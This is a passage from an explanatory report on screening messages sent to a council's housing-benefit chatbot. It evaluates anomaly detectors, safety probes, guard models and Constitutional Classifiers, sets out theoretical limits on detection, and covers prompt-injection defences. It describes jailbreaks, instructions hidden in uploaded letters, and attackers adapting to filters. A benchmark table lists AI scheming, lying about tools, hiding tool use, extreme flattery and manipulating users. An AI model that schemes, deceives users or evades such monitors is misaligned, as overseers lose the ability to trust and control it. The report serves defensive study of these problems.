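The proof doesn't depend on where the new prompt is. Suppose the council examines 1,000 messages at a time with k set to 5. The ball around an ordinary rent question contains 25 of the 5,000 reference questions on average, and so does the ball around a single attack, however strange. A strange message has a much larger ball, but recall and coverage depend only on how many reference questions are inside.

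Precision and density do not have this weakness, because they use only the balls around reference questions. A council that screens messages one at a time would have to rely on those two measures, so the results without recall and coverage are a better guide to the performance it would get. T3 might, however, be very good at detecting a sudden flood of near-identical attacks.

### Different harm or a different source

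The second premise requires the detector to measure the difference between attacks and ordinary use. In most of the tests, the harmful and safe prompts also came from different sources. For example, the researchers compared social media posts from OffensEval with instructions to an AI assistant. A detector that could only recognise social media posts would have done very well on this test, but it would also have flagged harmless posts, such as one about a holiday.

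The same problem affects the results on specialised subjects. T3 had an AUROC of nearly 1.00 on harmful prompts about programming and about human resources, which the researchers see as evidence that harmful prompts have consistent features across subjects. But the safe prompts were general instructions, so a detector that flagged every question about human resources would also have scored well.

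T3 also gave stable results in 14 languages. On one multilingual collection, the one-class version's AUROC stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. The paper describes the training prompts as English. If the safe test prompts were also English, a detector that flagged everything in Polish would have scored perfectly on Polish. The council can't tell from these results whether T3 would let a harmless Polish message through.

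Some of the harmful prompts seem better disguised. An attack called HILL rewrites dangerous requests as questions from a student, who might claim to be studying chemistry. T3 missed only 2 of 46 such prompts. However, the safe prompts came from Dolly, so the test doesn't show whether T3 would also flag a real student who wrote in that style. On another collection, WildGuardMix, the researchers counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labeled harmless, so a detector scores better if it flags odd but harmless prompts.

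The paper's theory has the same limitation. It proves that, with enough prompts, the four measures can reveal that two collections differ. For large samples,

expected coverage = 1 − average of exp(−λ k r(y)) over the harmful prompts

where λ is the number of safe prompts divided by the number of new ones, and r(y) is how dense safe prompts are at y compared with harmful ones. With λ and k both 1, coverage averages 63% if the two collections have the same distribution. Now suppose that r is 0.5 for half of the harmful prompts and 1.5 for the other half. Coverage falls to 59%. Over thousands of prompts that gap is unmistakable, but a single prompt's coverage is either 0 or 1 and says very little about which collection it came from. Nothing in the theorem refers to harm, either. It would apply equally to harmless messages in Polish.

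### Classifiers that learned the wrong thing

Experiments on a different kind of detector show how easily a detector can mistake a prompt's source for harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The probes were trained on the model's activity at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts.

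Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection and tested them on other collections. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes on two Llama 3.1 models classified correctly.

| Model size and harmful training data | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
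|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| 70B, BeaverTails | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last probe missed nearly every harmful request from a new collection, while a coin toss would have caught half of them. Results were similar for Gemma and Qwen models, and neither a larger model nor an earlier layer fixed the problem.

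Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned superficial patterns. They first tried naive Bayes classifiers, which used only counts of words and short phrases. Tested within the same collections, these classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate, and most were above 95%. This shows that a detector can separate these collections without understanding harm. It doesn't prove that the probes were counting words, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

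In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o kept the form of each request but replaced the harmful part with something innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites correctly, flagging the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently been reacting to the wording.

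Alarming words also caused the detectors to flag harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, 40% to 80% of the time.

The rewrites weren't perfect controls. The researchers told GPT-4o to use words that sounded similar, and one example in the instructions turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some of the results were probably odd sentences that no ordinary user would write. The researchers don't report how well the probes detected paraphrased harmful requests. If detection had fallen there too, the case that the probes rely on wording would be stronger.

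The models seemed to distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones better than the probes did. When the researchers asked three small models whether a prompt was safe, the answers were at least 96% correct on two collections of harmless prompts and two of harmful ones. They didn't report the same test on the rewrites, so some of that success could also come from easy cues.

These probes were trained on labelled examples of both safe and harmful prompts, while T3 was trained only on safe ones. Training leads a probe to use whatever separates its two collections, but an anomaly detector is trained without the second collection. The findings are therefore stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about anomaly detectors. But the benchmarks overlap, since T3's tests also compare Alpaca and Dolly with AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails, so high scores on them can't establish that a detector recognises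 harm.

### Failures that nobody trained for

It is hard to test how commercial safety classifiers handle attacks that nobody has catalogued, because these classifiers have already learned from a vast range of known ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, got around this by training their own classifiers, which they call guard models, on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They then tested them on seven kinds of bad behaviour that they had kept out of the training.

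The detectors in the benchmark score whole conversations, including the model's replies, which an input filter doesn't receive. The prompts are unusual in four of the seven test sets. In the other three, only the replies are strange, for example because the model flatters the user absurdly.

The researchers tried four additions to the guard model or alternatives to it:

- several guard models, with the highest of their scores counting
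- the perplexity of the conversation under a model trained on safe ones
- the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activity from its activity on safe conversations
- a general model that they asked how well a conversation followed a set of principles and how certain it was

To combine a guard model with an anomaly detector, they added the two scores,

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

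and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. This avoids tuning the detector on the failures it is supposed to discover. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The first row, which the researchers include in their average, covers unsafe conversations like those in the training data. The last row covers harmless conversations that they translated into Swahili.

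| Conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of a familiar kind | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure program code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
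| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the eight rows above | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Harmless, in Swahili (should pass) | 0.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

The anomaly detectors helped most with jailbreaks, which of the seven are closest to the attacks that worry the council. The 24-percentage-point gain is good evidence that a prompt's unfamiliarity carries some information about danger that a safety classifier misses. A small guard model with both detectors also did slightly better on average than a model about 20 times its size with neither.

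The detectors still missed nearly all of the insecure code and the lies about tools. Perplexity missed them partly because it is averaged over long conversations. More troublingly, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of those with insecure code, so whether it flagged a conversation had little to do with whether the conversation was dangerous.

Feng and colleagues propose adding harmless but unusual prompts to the reference data as they turn up. Adding only 20 Swahili examples cut the false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, while average detection stayed at 44.8%. This works for a group of users that the deployer knows about, but it wouldn't prevent false alarms for the first users from a group that nobody had thought of. The researchers also didn't measure whether harmful conversations in Swahili became harder to detect.

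Suppose the council used such a detector, and it reacted to Polish as this one did to Swahili. Each day it would flag 197 of the 200 legitimate Polish messages and about 96 of all the other legitimate messages.

These extra false alarms matter for judging the gain, because a deployer can also catch more by lowering the guard model's threshold. When the researchers let the guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 44.1% without any anomaly detector. Adding both detectors at the 1% setting gave 45.7%. If even one legitimate message in a hundred were as unfamiliar to the detectors as Swahili, both approaches would have a total false alarm rate of about 2%, and the detectors' advantage would be only 1.6 percentage points. The anomaly detectors might do better on jailbreaks alone, but only average figures are available for the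 looser threshold.

Another option is to train on a wider variety of failures, which helped with some unseen failures but not others. For the smallest Gemma model, the researchers trained one guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with separate guard models, each trained on one extra failure, and counted a detection if any of these flagged the conversation. The single model caught 70% of scheming, compared with 36% for the separate models, but did no better on jailbreaks, at 44% compared with 46%.

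### A test that would separate the explanations

To find out whether a detector responds to harm, the council would need harmful and harmless messages that match in everything else. Staff could write 200 pairs, with the same person writing both messages in each. The harmless message in a pair might be "My partner moved in last month. How do I report that?" and the harmful one "My partner moved in last month. How do I keep that off my claim?" Both have the same subject and style and are about the same length.

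The council could then translate some pairs into Polish and rewrite others in dialect, so that harmless messages look unusual as often as harmful ones. It should score each message on its own, because a batch of harmful messages could make detection artificially easy. None of the writers should have contributed to the reference set.

The table shows what to expect from three detectors, each of which responds to only one thing.

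| The detector responds to | Within a matched pair | Harmless message in dialect | Harmless message from an unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful message scores higher | Passes | Passes |
| Style | Scores about equal | Flagged | Flagged only if the style differs |
| Source | Scores about equal | Passes if the source is familiar | Flagged |

If a detector's scores were unrelated to harm, it would give the harmful message the higher score in about half of the pairs. With 200 pairs, the result would usually fall between 43% and 57%. A result of 60% would therefore be evidence that the scores are related to harm, but the detector would still be far too weak to be a useful filter.

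The closest test is OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, along with a set of toxic prompts. *Trust The Typical* reports an AUROC of 0.93 for the one-class detector after training on 3,500 of the harmless prompts. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed 25% of the toxic prompts, and the mixture version missed 22%. LlamaGuard missed 15%. These results are the best evidence for the strong version of the argument, because both kinds of prompt came from one benchmark. However, they came from separate subsets, so their style may differ, and T3 again had other toxic prompts in the batch to help it.

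The researchers also gave T3 a safety analysis of each prompt, written by another language model. This lowered the one-class detector's AUROC on OR-Bench from 0.93 to 0.86. They suggest the explicit safety labels made borderline harmless prompts look more like harmful ones.

No detector did significantly better than chance in a second test, which came closer to matched pairs. The researchers used HH-RLHF, a collection in which people chose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. They blame the data for the result, since many of the "safe" replies contain profanity and the two replies in a pair may differ by a single word. That objection is fair, and a rejected reply may also be merely the worse of two harmless ones. But the appendix lists the same collection among the four sources of safe text for the main experiments,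 so the profanity may have affected those results too.

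## What these filters cannot stop

A tenant who wants to leave her partner off her benefit claim could ask whether her benefit will change if he moves in. Honest tenants ask the same question, and a filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish between identical messages. This overlap limits how accurately any detector, however well designed, can separate unwanted messages from legitimate ones.

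### A ceiling on detection

Let P be the distribution of legitimate messages and Q the distribution of unwanted ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set of messages A:

TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no messages in common. Now let A be the set of messages that a detector flags. Its detection rate is Q(A) and its false alarm rate is P(A), so

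detection rate − false alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.2 and the false alarm rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of unwanted messages. The table shows a made-up example of such a case, in which people ask only three questions about a partner moving in, with invented shares for each.

| Message | Honest tenants | Tenants hiding a partner |
|---|---|---|
| "Will my benefit change if my partner moves in?" | 60% | 50% |
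| "How do I report that my partner has moved in?" | 40% | 30% |
| "How do I keep my partner off my claim?" | 0% | 20% |

The distance is half the sum of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.2. Flagging only the last question catches 20% of the dishonest tenants and no honest ones. To catch more, the filter has to flag questions that honest tenants ask more often than dishonest ones do. If it also flags the first question at random one time in 60, the false alarm rate rises to 1% and the detection rate to 20.8%.

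In other cases, the best detector is far below the ceiling. Suppose that the scores of legitimate and unwanted messages form two bell curves of equal width, again with a distance of 0.2. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a threshold on the score then catches only 3.4% of unwanted messages. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a paper on the privacy of training data, gives a bound that is tighter at low false alarm rates. For a false alarm rate α of at most one half,

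detection rate ≤ α + √(c α (1 − α))

where c is the average of (q(x)/p(x) − 1)² over legitimate inputs. For the two bell curves, this gives 6.4%.

The distance also depends on which legitimate messages the council includes. If 2% of them concern a new partner, a filter that flags every message on that subject could catch all the tenants who are hiding a partner, with an overall false alarm rate of 2%. But it would also flag every honest tenant who wrote about a partner moving in. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, analyses the same problem in software for detecting AI-written essays. If a university wants no student to face a false alarm rate above 1%, the share of AI-written essays the software can catch is limited by the student whose writing is closest to the AI's. In Garland's example, that distance is 0.05, so the software can catch at most 6% of them.

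The council can't easily measure the limit on how well a filter can work, because that limit depends on the distance between the distributions of wanted and unwanted messages, and a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on that distance. If half of all messages are unwanted and a classifier labels a share a of all messages correctly, the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 60% therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.2, but a better classifier might reveal a larger one.

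### What normal examples can teach

The ceiling applies even to a detector that knows both distributions, and an anomaly detector learns from only one. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when one is enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best detector of its type as it receives more normal examples, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every case under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this if the foreign data can be anything.

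Overlap is one reason. The best verdict on "Will my benefit change if my partner moves in?" depends on how many of the people asking it are dishonest, and honest questions contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal data + α × lowest error on foreign data

for every share α of foreign data. A detector that passes everything makes no errors on normal data, and one that flags everything makes none on foreign data, so the right-hand side is zero if both are available. When the two kinds of data overlap, no single detector can avoid both errors. The left-hand side is then above zero and the condition fails.

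Learning can also fail when normal and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection of non-overlapping data is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of limited length meet that condition. But in a later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove that when performance is measured by AUROC, detectors of limited complexity also fail if the number of possible inputs is finite but large enough.

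They also identify favourable conditions, such as images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both subject and style, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They find that several of the negative results become positive when uniform learnability is replaced with non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. This helps with a pasta recipe, which is far from any question about rent, but not with a question that honest and dishonest tenants both ask, because no number of examples can lift a detector above the ceiling.

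*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs theoretical language models for which no computationally efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones. The result doesn't show that any commercial model has this property, but it means no such filter can be guaranteed to work for every model.

### When the sender can adapt

Attackers may study the filter first, unlike people who ask a housing-benefit chatbot for recipes, and then Q is no longer fixed. Suppose the council's filter caught 95% of last year's attacks. By the same inequality, its detection rate on this year's attacks can differ from 95% by as much as the distance between the two years' attacks. That distance is 1 if the new attacks have nothing in common with the old ones, so last year's rate guarantees nothing about them. The false alarms continue, because honest tenants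 still write as they did before.

Researchers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the specific defence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who build such defences at Anthropic, accept in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically find new attacks on defences that used to work.

Narrow filters can still hinder attackers who adapt to them. To get past the council's filter, a message has to resemble a question about housing benefit and still make the model misbehave. Many requests can't do both, and someone who wants free help with Python will probably go to a general assistant instead. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one disguised attack and to 49%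 under another. The loss depends on the disguise, and they expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Adapting also takes repeated attempts, which the deployer can record. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends logging enough to notice the model's failed attempts to use its tools, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

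### Filters trained on named harms

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that learn what to reject instead of what is normal. The developers write a "constitution" of principles about what to allow and forbid, and use it to generate many synthetic training prompts. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a week-long public challenge, one participant found a method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

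Their own 2026 system uses less compute. Its first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes, which adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, and the system combines both scores to make the final decision. The table compares this system with the older design and two intermediate versions. All four screen for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a serious breach if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

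| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Much of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from the threshold settings. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with their own thresholds, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The breach rates are also less certain than they look. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four on average, but if breaches occur at random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

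No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Nobody found one against the third system in the table during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether such a method is found therefore depends on who is trying and for how long.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, these classifiers would refuse about five messages to the council a day, whereas an anomaly filter with a 1% false alarm rate stops 98 legitimate ones. The classifiers have a much easier task, because almost nobody asks a benefits chatbot about nerve agents and the developers can say in advance what a forbidden answer contains. Reading the reply also helps, because the distance between two distributions can only stay the same or grow when the detector sees more. But a classifier for weapons would pass the pasta recipe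 and the question about hiding a partner, so the council would still need another way to handle both.

### Misuse that looks normal

Suppose a tenant writes that her rent has gone up to £950 when it is really £700. The input filter receives the same words that an honest tenant would send. If liars and honest tenants write identically, the distance between their messages is zero, and no filter can stop a larger share of liars than of honest tenants. Checking the output won't help either, because the reply will be equally ordinary. The useful control is to have someone check her claim against the tenancy agreement before the payment changes.

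OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar point with a customer support agent who can give refunds. Customers sometimes mislead the agent, for example by claiming that a refund never arrived. The company therefore uses a separate system to limit how much the agent can pay out, whatever the agent believes.

Harm can also be spread over several messages. Over a week, someone might ask which changes a claimant has to report, what evidence the council accepts and how long its checks take. A filter that judges messages separately sees three good questions. If the messages are independent and each has a distance of δ from legitimate ones, the distance for n of them together is at most

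1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

Judging ten messages together raises the ceiling on detection from 6% to 41% when δ is 0.05 and the false alarm rate is 1% per conversation. Garland cites earlier work showing that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, or 400 at this distance, and one person's messages are rarely independent.

Few tenants will ever send 400 messages, so an account that does may stand out in the logs. Logs can also reveal patterns across users. *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, notes that some abuse, such as a coordinated attempt to overload the system, is visible only in statistics. If the danger is what someone could piece together from many answers, the council can also limit the total information the chatbot discloses to each account.

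Instructions hidden in documents are a different problem, because the user may be innocent. A tenant might ask the chatbot to summarise a letter from her landlord that contains instructions for the model, perhaps in a form that people can't see. Her message is a reasonable request for a summary, so a filter that checks only the message would miss the instructions in the letter.

The council can filter the letter too, and FINOS advises filtering wherever information crosses a boundary. It also advises checking documents before the application converts them into embeddings for later search, because their contents are hard to inspect afterwards. But normal documents vary far more than normal questions. Claimants send payslips, court orders, bank statements and medical letters, in many layouts and languages. Letters also contain many legitimate instructions, such as a landlord's request for direct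 payment. Anomalies would be easier to detect on an upload page that accepts only payslips, using a filter trained only on payslips.

OpenAI reports that filters of this kind usually miss well-developed injections, which increasingly resemble the tricks that people use on each other. It compares detecting them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The remaining controls act after an injection has passed the filter. For instance, if ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block the transfer or show the user the information and ask for confirmation. An output check could similarly stop the council's chatbot from revealing another claimant's address, whatever the cause.

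### Limiting what the application can do

Hidden instructions are hard to prevent because language models don't separate instructions from data, according to David C, a technical director at the NCSC. A model receives the system prompt, the question and the letter as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. He compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the data separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved.

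He advises developers to concentrate on fixed rules, enforced outside the model, that limit what the system can do. They should assume that an attacker who controls the model can use every tool it has. He also passes on a rule from a public discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under that rule, while the council's chatbot reads the landlord's letter, it could do only what the landlord could do, so it couldn't approve a claim.

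Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may be a poor use for a language model.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language model applications, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of losses. Excessive agency, which covers systems that can do more than they should, ranks third, according to SC Media.

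A rough calculation shows why permissions matter so much. If every attack that gets past the filter succeeds, the expected loss per attack is

(1 − detection rate) × damage from a successful attack

If a filter catches half of all attacks and each one it misses does £1,000 of damage, the average loss per attempted attack is £500. Detection would have to reach 99.5% to bring this down to £5, and an adaptive attacker could undo the improvement. Removing the chatbot's power to change records might cut the damage to £10, which would also bring the average loss to £5 with detection still at 50%. This works equally well against attacks nobody has seen.

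Narrower access makes the chatbot less useful. If it can only draft a change of circumstances, the tenant has to confirm the draft and a member of staff has to approve it, which may take days. The council could reserve staff approval for changes that increase a payment or redirect it to another bank account, and let the chatbot update a phone number once the tenant confirms. Limiting access also doesn't prevent bad advice. A chatbot with no access to records can still wrongly tell a tenant that she needn't report her partner, and she may have to repay the benefit later.
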